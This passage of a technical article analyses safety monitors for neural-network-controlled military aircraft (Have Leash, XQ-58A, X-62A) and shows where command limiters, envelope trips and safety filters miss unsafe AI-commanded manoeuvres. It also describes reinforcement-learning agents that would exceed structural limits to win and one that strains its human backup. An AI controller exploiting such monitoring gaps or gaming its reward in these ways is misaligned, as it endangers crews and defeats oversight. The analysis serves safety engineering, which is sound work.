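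The dependence on the safety pilot is most serious for violent manoeuvres. A turn that trips the load-factor limit could also make the pilot black out, and control then passes to that pilot. Hobbs and colleagues ask safety pilots to judge their own health before the flight and to end the test early if they suspect they are becoming impaired. These precautions would help with fatigue or nausea, but they would not have helped the student who lost consciousness over Arizona.

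All three layers also use the same reports of the two aircraft's positions. At 300 knots an aircraft covers about 100 feet in a fifth of a second, so if the two positions were recorded that far apart, the calculated distance can be wrong by up to 100 feet. Hobbs and colleagues ask for synchronised clocks and for checks that reject implausible values. Unlike the automatic layers, the pilot can also look out of the window.

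### The four soft safety constraints

Hobbs and colleagues define these soft constraints for the final part of the rejoin:

- Tail-nose separation applies when the wingman is within 500 feet of the lead, measured horizontally. The wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail, and the wingman should be in the rear half of the space around the lead.
- The altitude stack applies at the same range. The wingman should fly no higher than the lead, so that the safety pilot can keep the lead in sight.
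- Smooth closure applies between 100 and 300 feet. The wingman should approach at less than 10 feet per second and avoid abrupt turns, climbs or accelerations towards the lead.
- The jet wash criterion keeps the wingman out of the disturbed air behind the lead. It should stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead has flown in the past 60 seconds.

They left these constraints soft mainly because the risk grows with the time an aircraft spends violating them. A quick pass through jet wash may do no harm, depending on the aircraft, but staying in it may cause excessive wear or loss of control. Losing sight of the lead for a few seconds is also safe in some circumstances.

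An RTA constraint normally has to hold at every instant, so it poorly suits a condition that an aircraft may break briefly. Engineers could add a timer to the state x and forbid more than a certain number of seconds in the jet wash, but they would have to know how many seconds are safe for each aircraft, speed and distance. Hobbs and colleagues call even their 50-foot zone an oversimplification and place knowledge of jet wash outside the RTA filter's scope.

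This reason is weaker for tail-nose separation and the altitude stack, which are simple inequalities over positions that the filter already receives. Engineers could specify a strict version of each, though it would sometimes intervene when the danger was small. The filter would then have to satisfy more constraints with the same few commands, and it might not always find a command that satisfied them all. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how hard adding the soft constraints to the filter would be.

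In the meantime, training penalises the neural network for violating the soft constraints, which should make violations less common but does not rule them out. Training maximises total reward, and a quicker rejoin can be worth more than the penalty for a brief violation. The network may also behave differently in situations the simulation did not include.

### A position that the RTA filter accepts

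The tail-nose formula shows how far a soft constraint can differ from the collision limit. Let r be the horizontal distance between reference points on the two aircraft, and θ the aspect angle, which is 0° when the wingman is directly behind the lead and 90° when it is alongside. The gap between the lead's tail and the wingman's nose, measured along the lead's direction of flight, is

TNS = r cos|θ| − LL − FL

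Hobbs and colleagues set FL, the distance from the wingman's nose to its reference point, at 25 feet for both the F-16 and the Learjet. We assume that LL, the distance from the lead's reference point to its tail, is also 25 feet, that the filter's collision limit ρ_c is 100 feet, and that both aircraft are at the same height.

Now put the wingman 120 feet from the lead at an aspect angle of 60°. The gap is

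TNS = 120 × 0.5 − 25 − 25 = 10 feet

The soft constraint sets a minimum of 50 feet, so the wingman is 40 feet too far forward. But the RTA filter's constraint is φ = 120 − 100 = 20 feet, which is positive, so the filter does not act.

When the wingman is directly behind the lead, the two limits are the same, because a distance of 100 feet leaves a tail-nose gap of exactly 50 feet. They differ more as the wingman moves to the side. At 60° it must be 200 feet away to satisfy the soft constraint, but the filter still accepts 100. With these assumed figures, about 61 per cent of the area that the filter permits within 500 feet of the lead violates tail-nose separation. The violating area includes all the permitted space ahead of the lead and a strip alongside it.

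The jet wash criterion narrows the choice from the other side. At 120 feet, the tail-nose constraint allows aspect angles up to about 34°. If the lead has been flying straight, a wingman at the same height must be at more than about 25° to stay 50 feet from its path. The wingman can therefore satisfy both constraints only in a band of about nine degrees on each side of the lead. (It could also fly more than 50 feet below the lead and avoid the modelled jet wash altogether.)

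The RTA filter can push the wingman out of this band. Suppose the wingman is 120 feet away at 30°, where it satisfies both constraints, and the network commands it to fly closer. The filter computes the smallest change to that command that will preserve the 100-foot distance. It may be enough to let the wingman slide sideways around the lead. At 60° and the same distance, φ is still 20 feet, but the tail-nose gap has shrunk from 54 feet to 10. The filter might instead add a slight climb, which could take the wingman above the lead and hide the lead from the safety pilot.

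Hobbs and colleagues anticipated that the filter's commands might violate soft constraints, and wrote two requirements for that case. The safety pilot must be told that the RTA system does not protect against such violations. If one of the filter's commands causes a violation, the pilot decides whether to intervene.

These requirements make the limits of the RTA system clear. They prevent a pilot who sees that the filter is active from making the dangerous assumption that it protects the whole formation. But whether the soft constraints are met then depends entirely on what the pilot notices and does.

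### Whether the pilot can do the job

The cockpit displays show whether the RTA filter is active, intervening, off or faulty, along with the state of the envelope monitor and some information about what the network is doing. Hobbs and colleagues do not list any display of the soft constraints, so the pilot has to judge them from the position data and the view outside. The pilot must distinguish a 10-foot gap from a 50-foot one at an angle, notice when the wingman closes at more than 10 feet per second (about six knots), and remember where the lead was flying up to a minute earlier to avoid its jet wash.

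A computer could help without taking control. The position reports already reach the cockpit, and a simple display could use them to calculate the tail-nose gap, the height difference and the closing speed. A false alarm would distract the pilot but would not move the aircraft or end the test, so constraints that are too uncertain to enforce may still be precise enough to justify a warning.

The altitude stack exists to keep the lead in the safety pilot's view, and the pilot can lose sight of the lead if the wingman climbs above it. This makes it harder to judge the other soft constraints and check the RTA filter. On the Learjet, the view also depends on which side the pilot sits. Hobbs and colleagues require the pilot to intervene after losing sight of the lead for long enough that a collision could follow, but they do not specify a number of seconds.

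As in the F-16 section, we assume that an alert pilot takes 2.5 seconds to act. A wingman closing from directly behind at 10 feet per second travels 25 feet in that time, half of the 50-foot tail-nose gap. At any closing speed above 20 feet per second, the aircraft collide before the pilot acts.

This calculation matters when the RTA filter has failed and the pilot has to take over. The pilot can do so in time only if the wingman has been closing slowly, and no automatic layer enforces smooth closure, which is another constraint. A fast approach could therefore make the human backup ineffective before the filter fails.

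Because the soft constraints allow brief violations, a pilot who sees one has to spend more time judging whether it will be brief. Waiting a few seconds would help, but the pilot may need those seconds to recover the aircraft. The pilot also has a reason to wait, since an early takeover wastes the test. Hobbs and colleagues treat premature takeover as an unsafe control action in its own right, and want pilots briefed on the automatic limits before every test so that they do not take over unnecessarily.

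A signed briefing sheet would be enough to verify that the safety pilot has been told about the RTA system's limits, but it would not show that the pilot can detect a violation and respond in time. Hobbs and colleagues want designers to set acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms for the RTA system, but they set no such rates for the pilot.

Simulator trials could supply the missing evidence. Engineers could script a controller to break each soft constraint at unexpected moments, and measure how often the pilots noticed, how long they took and how often they intervened needlessly. A team would need about 300 independent trials without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that pilots miss fewer than one violation in a hundred. Even then, pilots who know that the trials are about spotting violations would probably be more alert than after an hour of uneventful flying.

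To save money and reduce risk, the team may replace the lead aircraft in early flight tests with a simulated one that sends position signals to the wingman. This is a sensible way to test the RTA filter, because a mistake cannot cause a collision. However, the safety pilot cannot see a simulated aircraft through the window. Unless the team also uses a ground simulator with a realistic outside view, the pilot's visual monitoring will not be properly tested until two real aircraft fly together.

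This allocation is still reasonable for a short experiment in clear weather. The safety pilot has trained for the task, knows what each test should look like and can end it without having to diagnose the problem. Written soft constraints also give the pilot more specific guidance than a general instruction to watch for trouble. But the allocation does not carry over to the unmanned wingman that Have Leash is meant to prepare for, which would have no safety pilot and so nobody to monitor its four soft constraints. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only part of what an operational system would need.

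### The argument for airworthiness

A military aircraft also needs a finding that it is airworthy. At the time of the study, the criteria were in MIL-HDBK-516C, the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, a handbook that guides airworthiness authorities but cannot itself serve as a contractual requirement. The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) warned programme offices that software such as neural networks typically does not meet some of the handbook's verification expectations. Offices that use it for safety-critical functions may need a special architecture and a tailored set of criteria.

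Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, a team that overlaps with the one behind the Have Leash analysis, worked out how RTA could fill that gap. The usual reasoning has the form

C ∧ V ∴ P

If engineers have verified the controller's properties C and the vehicle's properties V, they conclude that the aircraft has the safety properties P. For a neural network, C may be impossible to verify. RTA changes the reasoning to

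C′ ∧ R ∧ V′ ∴ P

where R stands for the verified properties of the RTA system, and C′ and V′ are sets of controller and vehicle properties that should be easier to verify. Engineers no longer have to show that every command from the network is safe. They have to show that every command passes through the filter, and that the filter's output always satisfies the constraints.

Rowanhill and colleagues examined two sections of the handbook and found two criteria for which this substitution would help. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether software contributes to hazardous events. RTA evidence can only partly satisfy this criterion, because the evidence covers only hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. In Have Leash, it could support a claim about the minimum distance from the lead, but not one about jet wash.

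Criterion 15.2.3 asks for a plan to verify all the system's functions, and Rowanhill and colleagues see no such limitation here. The difference comes from what each criterion measures. The RTA system's function is to satisfy a specified set of constraints, and engineers can verify that function completely even if the set is incomplete. A system could therefore fully meet 15.2.3 while its wingman flew 10 feet behind the lead's tail.

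The substitution also takes a lot of work, because the argument needs 51 pieces of evidence, including mathematical proofs, simulation results, expert reviews and an STPA. Engineers must show that their models of the aircraft are good enough, that they have set realistic limits on disturbances such as wind, and that the filter can satisfy all its constraints at once. The evidence that a constraint is the right one is a written specification, a peer review and a sign-off by the responsible authority. This part of the argument rests on human judgement, as ASTM's definition of a safe state did.

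The argument's central claim also applies only while the network and its RTA filter have uninterrupted control of the aircraft, because Rowanhill and colleagues define a safe command as one that maintains the constraints now and for as long as that control lasts. In Have Leash, a safety trip or a takeover by the pilot interrupts it. The argument does not establish that the pilot can recover the aircraft from its state at that point, or will do so. Someone would have to show this separately, along with the safety pilot's ability to guard the soft constraints.

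Rowanhill and colleagues did not have time to analyse several other important parts of the handbook, including its sections on systems and control behaviour. The handbook has since changed. *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), a notice from the consultancy Dayton Aerospace, dates the new edition to 29 May 2026. The company's earlier *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025) predicted that existing contracts would keep the old edition, new contracts would use the new one, and most criteria about engineering processes would disappear. A new programme would therefore have to match the argument to the new criteria.

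The new edition separates the checks that engineers must complete before flight testing from those they can leave until the aircraft enters operation. For a system like Have Leash, the checks before flight testing could rely on a safety pilot. Before an unmanned version entered service, the later checks would need evidence that something else keeps the wingman out of the jet wash and behind the lead's tail.

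## What command limits and envelope trips missed on the XQ-58A

The Have Leash study relied on a safety pilot in the cockpit. On 25 July 2023 a neural network flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet from the American company Kratos. A remote pilot could disconnect the network but had no direct view from the aircraft. In an STPA hazard analysis before the flight, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that the aircraft's automatic protections would not prevent some dangerous manoeuvres, and that the remote pilot could not always tell whether the network was flying.

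Ryan Bowers, the lead test engineer, and John Thomas of MIT, a co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, describe the analysis in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*. The flight lasted three hours over the Eglin range in Florida, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. The laboratory had developed the networks, or agents, through reinforcement learning, with millions of hours of simulation and some flights on the X-62.

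An agent received the aircraft's state, its safety limits and information about other objects nearby. It sent back three commands: a roll rate, a throttle setting and a normal load factor, which is the lift force divided by the aircraft's weight. The aircraft's flight computer turned these into movements of the control surfaces. The aircraft and the agents came from completely separate programmes and were not designed to work together.

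### An agent that "could do anything at any time"

The team met three times. The first session combined four days of training with an analysis of the aircraft alone. The second lasted five days and added the AI to the analysis. In the third, the team spent two more days analyzing the AI in more detail. The team concentrated on how people would run the flight test and did not examine the software's internal design.

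They treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time". This spared them from having to explain the network's behaviour, which Bowers and Thomas say can be difficult. It also meant that nobody had to estimate how likely the agent was to command a dive. The team only had to ask whether the protections around the agent could handle the dive if it came. Those protections fell into three groups:

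| Group | Safeguard | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | Command limiters | Clip each of the agent's commands to a minimum and a maximum |
| Aircraft | Envelope trips | Disconnect the agent if the aircraft exceeds a speed or altitude limit |
| Autonomy | Training in simulation | Teaches the agent to stay within the limits |
| Autonomy | Redundant envelope trips | Make the agent disable itself if the aircraft exceeds a limit |
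| Test procedure | Manual disconnection | Lets the remote pilot disable the agent at any time |
| Test procedure | Abort limits | Require the team to disable the agent if the aircraft exceeds any limit |
| Test procedure | Briefings | Prepare the team for possible unsafe behaviour |

In Have Leash, a safety trip would have given control straight to the safety pilot. On the XQ-58A, a trip first started an automatic transition manoeuvre, which levelled the wings, brought the nose to the horizon and steadied the speed before giving control to the remote pilot. This is sensible because a remote pilot cannot feel the aircraft move and may need a few seconds to understand its situation.

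The black-box assumption sharply reduces the value of the autonomy group of safeguards, because an agent that could do anything could also act contrary to its training. The agent's ability to disable itself counts as protection only if the code for it is separate from the network. The remaining protections are the aircraft's limiters and trips and the people running the test.

### Commands that are safe one at a time

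A command limiter is among the simplest safety monitors. If the agent commands a roll rate of 50 degrees per second and the maximum is 30, the limiter passes on 30. It limits load factor and throttle in the same way. Bowers and Thomas found that limiting each input separately could not prevent unsafe combinations.

Suppose the agent commands a roll rate of 20 degrees per second for three seconds, then stops rolling, which leaves the aircraft banked at 60 degrees. Throughout, the agent commands a load factor of 1 (1 g), the normal value for straight and level flight. A limiter would not clip any of these commands.

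In a bank, however, part of the lift points sideways. With φ as the bank angle and n as the load factor, the part that holds the aircraft up is n cos φ times its weight. The aircraft therefore accelerates downwards at

a = g(1 − n cos φ)

and from level flight it loses a height of

Δh = ½at²

in t seconds. At 60 degrees and 1 g, the lift supports only half the weight, so a is half of g, or 16.1 feet per second squared. After ten seconds the aircraft has sunk about 800 feet and is descending at 161 feet per second, nearly 9,700 feet per minute. To hold its height it would need 2 g. (The estimate treats the aircraft as a point and slightly overstates the sink rate once the descent steepens.)

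The altitude trip would catch this descent, provided the aircraft started above the altitude limit. The aircraft gains speed as it descends, so the speed trip might act first if the aircraft was already near its maximum speed. If it starts at 600 feet per second and thrust balances drag, an 800-foot drop adds only about 40 feet per second.

Either way, the protection comes late. Suppose the altitude limit is 800 feet below the starting height, the transition manoeuvre takes two seconds to level the wings, and the aircraft then pulls 2 g. The aircraft would sink about another 700 feet before it stopped descending, so the limit has to be at least that far above anything it must not hit. Starting the test higher gives the remote pilot more time to notice, but it also lets the descent rate increase. If the aircraft started 3,200 feet above the limit, it would reach the limit in about 20 seconds,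 descending nearly twice as fast. It would then need more than three times as much height to stop descending. The F-16's Auto GCAS avoids this problem by predicting the recovery path.

The limiters also kept no record of earlier commands, so the agent could command growing oscillations. Suppose the agent rolls left at 5 degrees per second, then right at 7.5, then left again, increasing the rate by half each time. If the limit is 30 degrees per second, the limiter passes the first five commands unchanged and reduces the sixth from about 38 to 30. This stops the oscillation from growing, but the aircraft keeps rolling from side to side at 30 degrees per second. If it stays near its original height and speed, neither envelope trip activates, and only a person can end the manoeuvre.

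Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres. A rule requiring a load factor of at least 1/cos φ, or 2 g at 60 degrees of bank, would forbid every deliberate descent. Engineers would have to enforce it only as the aircraft approached its lowest permitted altitude, so the limiter would need to calculate the remaining room from the height, the descent rate and the available lift. A limiter that does this is a safety filter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one that flew on the X-62 in September 2024.

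### A disconnect that was hard to rehearse

Because the limiters let some dangerous manoeuvres through, safety depended heavily on the envelope trips. The second finding was that the team could not easily change the altitude and airspeed at which the trips acted, so testing the automatic disconnect in flight meant flying the aircraft to its real limits.

If the real minimum altitude were 5,000 feet, for example, a team with an adjustable trip could set a practice limit of 15,000 feet, have the aircraft descend through it and see whether the agent disconnects. If it didn't, the remote pilot would have 10,000 feet to recover. With a fixed trip, the team would have to run the same test at 5,000 feet, where a failure leaves the least room. They would have to either accept that risk or rely on a disconnect they had tested only on the ground.

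Another group at Eglin had run a safer test five days before the Valkyrie flight. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the group used a small drone called the Osprey MK III, whose "watchdog" software enforced a user-defined airspace boundary. The testers deliberately programmed the drone's autonomy to fly out of the area. Each time the drone was about to cross the boundary, the watchdog disengaged the autonomy and sent the drone to a safe point. Because the testers chose the boundary, they could place it where a failure would do no harm.

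Adjustable limits carry the risk that someone may leave a practice value in place or type in the wrong one, but a check before take-off can address this. Bowers and Thomas still recommended adjustable limits, and wanted testers involved early enough in the design to ask for them.

### Whether the agent is flying

The remote pilot was the backup for everything the automatic protections missed, so the pilot needed to know who was in control. The pilot's display showed the aircraft's state and whether "autonomy mode" was on, but it did not directly show the agent's status or actions.

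The agent was not always in control when autonomy mode was enabled. It also had to request control, and the flight computer had to consent. The agent could later disable itself. In the team's diagram of the control structure, the autonomy operator, who loaded the agent's tasks, received a yes-or-no indication of whether the agent was in control. The remote pilot did not receive this indication and would have had to ask.

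A pilot who wrongly believes that the agent is flying may wait for it to make a correction that never comes, while one who doesn't realise it is flying may take its manoeuvre for a fault in the aircraft and look for the wrong remedy. Asking over the radio takes time. In the 60-degree bank, the aircraft sinks 200 feet in the first five seconds and another 600 in the next five, so a five-second exchange could account for most of the height lost.

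McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, found nearly the same fault in a very different aircraft, a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers and conventional guidance software. An indicator showed that the guidance system was healthy and should be able to take control, but not whether it had done so. If the system failed in flight and handed control back, the operator might not know. They proposed sounding a tone at the handover and having a second person watch the control mode and report any unexpected change.

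McCafferty and Bumgardner cite the XQ-58A analysis, so their work is not fully independent of it. But their aircraft had no neural network, which suggests that the fault comes from how designers report a shared control system's status to its operator and has little to do with machine learning. It is also the easiest of the three findings to address, since Bowers and Thomas asked only for an unambiguous indication of the agent's status.

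### Why procedures were a clumsy remedy

Bowers and Thomas concluded that the three groups of safeguards were "effective but imperfect". The aircraft's own mechanisms would not prevent all the likely problems. The team could cover the gaps by adding or changing test procedures, but they found that these fixes tended to be heavy-handed. Some were "band-aids", because the design could no longer be changed by then.

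The bank example shows why a procedure tends to be cruder than a design change. A computer can evaluate n cos φ many times a second, but a remote pilot can't, so the team would need a rule that a person can apply at a glance, such as disabling the agent whenever the bank exceeds 45 degrees. That rule would stop the dangerous descent at 60 degrees and 1 g, but it would also stop a level turn at 60 degrees and 2 g. It would still allow a 45-degree bank at 1 g, in which the aircraft sinks about 470 feet in ten seconds.

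A low limit on bank angle restricts ambitious tests more than simple ones. King's *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing* reports that the July flight covered standard flying and navigation tasks. On 22 August the agents flew the XQ-58A against simulated opponents. Air combat consists largely of steep turns, so a low bank limit would have ruled out much of what the team wanted to study.

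McCafferty and Bumgardner had the same problem. They examined 33 control actions and found 73 ways they could be unsafe, but most of their remedies became procedures because a test aircraft's configuration is usually locked by that stage. They could still improve some displays and instruments. Both teams would have benefited more from their analysis if they had done it earlier, and Bowers and Thomas recommend using STPA during design.

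The successful flight is weaker evidence about the safeguards than the analysis is. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said that the mission had "proved out" the multi-layer safety framework. But even if no dangerous event occurred, a three-hour flight rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only events that happen more than about once an hour on average. An uneventful flight also does not test the trips. The STPA identified ways in which the protections could fail, but did not estimate how often they would.

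### An error inside the trusted layer

The team assumed that the agent might do anything, but they trusted the flight computer underneath it, which ran the limiters, carried out the transition manoeuvre and moved the control surfaces. Every system has some part that must be trusted in this way, and another uncrewed jet was lost in April 2026 because the trusted part was wrong.

The YFQ-42A is a General Atomics prototype for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. On 6 April, one crashed shortly after take-off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) gives the cause as "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software after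 a joint review with the Air Force, and flights resumed on 20 May.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot is part of the flight autonomy software, which handles the basics of flying. The "AI pilot", or mission autonomy, is separate software from other companies that gives the flight software its instructions. The crash is therefore not evidence that AI pilots are dangerous. In run-time assurance terms, the fault was in the layer that a primary controller, and any monitor above it, would depend on.

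The fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot that General Atomics had developed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026). Engineers often trust a conventional component because it has a long service record, but a new one lacks that record even if it contains no neural network.

In their May statements, neither the company nor the Air Force explained how the miscalculation arose or what commands it produced. In general, an autopilot needs the correct weight and centre of gravity to fly an aircraft properly. The lift an aircraft needs is proportional to its weight, and its minimum flying speed rises with the square root of the weight. If the aircraft is 10 per cent heavier than the software calculates, the software will underestimate the minimum speed by about 5 per cent. The centre of gravity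 determines how strongly a given movement of the control surfaces pitches the nose up or down.

A command limiter would not necessarily help with such an error, because the command it receives may be reasonable and the mistake may enter afterwards, when the autopilot calculates how far to move the control surfaces. An envelope trip could still detect that the aircraft was too slow or too low, but a recovery manoeuvre that relies on the same autopilot would also use the wrong weight. Run-time assurance's guarantee assumes a correct model of the aircraft, and here the primary controller and the backup could share an incorrect one, much as the pilot and Auto GCAS shared a failed navigation unit near Osan.

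One remedy is to check the model against something the autopilot did not calculate. For a known thrust, a heavier aircraft accelerates more slowly along the runway, so a separate computer could compare the aircraft's speed with the expected value and stop the take-off if the two differ too much. This would reveal an error in weight but not in the centre of gravity.

In General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued on the day of the crash, a company spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". They protected people but did not save the aircraft. The Air Force's Colonel Timothy Helfrich told Defense One, in *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026), that the response vindicated its policy of accepting risk in testing to avoid it in operations. That policy is reasonable over an empty desert, where a crash loses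 only money and time. But the aircraft, now called the FQ-42 Vengeance, won an initial production contract in June, and Airforce Technology's *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* reports that it has already flown in formation with crewed F-35s and F-15Es. An autopilot error during such a flight could endanger the pilots of those aircraft.

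## AI pilots and safety filters on the X-62A fighter

Some of the agents behind the XQ-58A flight had already flown on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. On the X-62A, the safety pilot sits in the aircraft, and an automatic monitor checks more than 200 limits. AI agents have flown dogfights and dodged simulated missiles with these safeguards in place. In 2024 the aircraft also carried a safety filter called Guardrails, which kept it within limits on altitude, position and load factor while a human pilot tried to break them. Guardrails did not limit airspeed, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly.

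### A monitor older than the AI

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used the X-62A for more than two decades to study flight control software. The U.S. Air Force's *X62A Vista* lists a crew of two, a pilot and a safety pilot, and gives June 2021 as the date the NF-16D became the X-62A. The aircraft received new computers in 2022 so that it could run machine-learning software. *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022), from Calspan, which helps run the aircraft, explains that the experimental system works alongside the original flight control computer. Disconnecting an AI agent therefore leaves the safety pilot with an ordinary F-16.

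Both the safety pilot and the aircraft can disconnect the agent. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a safety trip disengages the experimental system, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the trips date from the late 1990s and the 2022 upgrade did not change them. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that for a moment after a trip things still look as if they are going wrong, and then they slowly get better. The safety pilot has to wait out that moment and so needs to know that a trip has happened, because a pilot who mistook an ordinary dive for the first second of a trip would wait for a recovery that had not been triggered.

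Hobbs and colleagues, who considered the X-62A for Have Leash, give examples of what the trips may monitor: airspeed, angle of attack, load factor, sideslip (the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from one side), and how far and how fast the control surfaces move. These all describe the X-62A itself and don't include its distance to the ground or to another aircraft, the two things a pilot is most likely to hit in a dogfight.

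Gray told The Air Current that every AI flight counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. That is a modest standard for dogfighting, which Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, called "inherently very dangerous". He pointed to dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades.

### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

The dogfights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme that began in simulation. In 2020 an agent from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none, as The Debrief's *DARPA's Groundbreaking "ACE" Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* recounts. But The Washington Times (2024) notes that nobody had yet trained the agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

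The early simulations also had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, according to Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA and is quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The team added such rules before the live flights. Without them, reinforcement learning rewards an agent for pulling harder than the wings allow whenever that helps it win. On the real aircraft, the load-factor trip would probably have stopped the agent, but it would have ended the test each time.

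AI first flew the X-62A in December 2022, for a total of more than 17 hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). The first dogfight against a crewed F-16 came in September 2023, and DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports that tests were continuing in 2024. The agents started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over a total of 21 test flights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, all 21 took place before the dogfights began.

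People enforced the rules that the automatic safety trips did not cover. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes the "knock-it-off" criteria for breaking off a fight. The X-62A had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

The separation rule leaves a safety pilot very little room to intervene, whereas the altitude rule leaves a great deal. Kohler reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet per second), presumably their combined closing speed. If they were flying straight at each other, they would go from 2,000 feet apart to the 1,000-foot limit in less than 0.6 seconds. The alert pilot assumed in earlier sections, who needs 2.5 seconds to act, would have to start reacting at 5,400 feet to intervene by the time the aircraft reached the limit. In a head-on pass, a safety pilot can therefore enforce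 the separation rule only by judging early whether the two paths will miss. Most of the protection comes from planning the pass with enough sideways distance and from both aircraft keeping to the plan.

Some of the rules went into the training instead. Pilots found that the agents closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Engineers at Shield AI added it to the training and report that precision and safety improved immediately in subsequent flights. As with Have Leash's smooth closure, the agents learned the rule, but no monitor enforced it.

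### What an unused switch proves

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to stop the AI agents during the dogfights, and Hefron said the same of the flights that led up to them. This is meaningful evidence of the agents' safety, because they had learned in simulation and were now flying a real aircraft against a human opponent, who could do things no simulation had included.

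The 21 flights without a takeover are weaker evidence about how often an agent would need stopping. If every flight had the same chance of requiring a takeover, this record would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance as high as 13 per cent, or about one flight in eight. The upper limit for any single agent would be higher, because the flights tested a series of agents, some of which may have flown only once or twice. If the magazine is right that the 21 flights came before the dogfights, they put no upper limit on the chance of a takeover during the dogfights.

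A safety monitor may also have disconnected the agent even though the pilots never used the switch. A safety trip does this without any action by the pilot, and neither Kohler nor Hefron reports how many trips occurred. The unused switch also does not show that the pilots would have taken over soon enough, because nothing tested whether they would. In a nose-to-nose pass at 1,760 feet per second, a pilot might not take over because all is well, or because there is too little time to decide.

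Colonel Valpiani gave better evidence in a statement quoted by The Debrief, where he said that the agents did not violate the training rules, which set out how pilots must behave in practice combat. Compliance with a rule such as the 1,000-foot separation can be checked afterwards against recorded positions, regardless of what the safety pilot noticed at the time. Valpiani also credited the aircraft's safety features with allowing the team to take "elevated technical risk". This is consistent with Gray's "low risk" if Valpiani meant that the agents could easily fail at their task and Gray meant that the aircraft was unlikely to be lost when they did.

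### Turning left by pushing

In the autumn of 2025 the X-62A flew in a project called Have Remy, for which students of the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade simulated missiles. The magazine *Aerospace America* reports about half a dozen flights with at least five agents, and Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) counts more than 100 test points. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and let the agent fly until it had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety parameter. Every run ended with the crew taking over, so a count of takeovers would not be comparable with one from the dogfights.

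The agents mostly did what a fighter pilot would expect, such as rolling upside down and pulling. But Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer in the front seat, told Aerospace America that one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, instead of banking left and pulling. The crew floated out of their seats in a wide outside turn, which ended in a dive.

The manoeuvre does turn the aircraft left. Pushing makes the lift negative, so with the wings banked to the right, the sideways part of the force points left. But the aircraft loses height faster than in a conventional turn. In the formula from the XQ-58A section, the downward acceleration is g(1 − n cos φ), where n is the load factor and φ the bank angle. If the agent banks 60 degrees and commands −1 g, the aircraft accelerates downwards at 1.5 g and drops about 600 feet in five seconds. A conventional left turn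 at the same bank and +1 g gives the same sideways force but loses only about 200 feet.

An agent trained in simulation does not feel nausea, so it has no reason to prefer a conventional turn unless its training penalises negative g. Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating" but does not mention a safety trip. Hobbs and colleagues had foreseen this problem in their analysis of Have Leash. In one of their scenarios, the controller stays within its limits but puts the pilot, who is its backup, under enough physical stress to impair a takeover.

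Lockheed Martin also tested algorithms that compare an agent's behavior in the air with its behavior in simulation. They could warn a crew that the training had not carried over to the real aircraft. They would not necessarily have flagged the outside turn, because an agent may well have learned it in simulation and flown it the same way in the air.

Earlier tests used simulated target data, but in April 2026 an agent used an infrared sensor to track a live T-38 jet and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). A tracking error can now send the agent towards the wrong place, and trips that monitor the X-62A's own motion would not detect anything unusual in a smooth, well-flown turn towards another aircraft.

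### Blending a pilot with a backup turn

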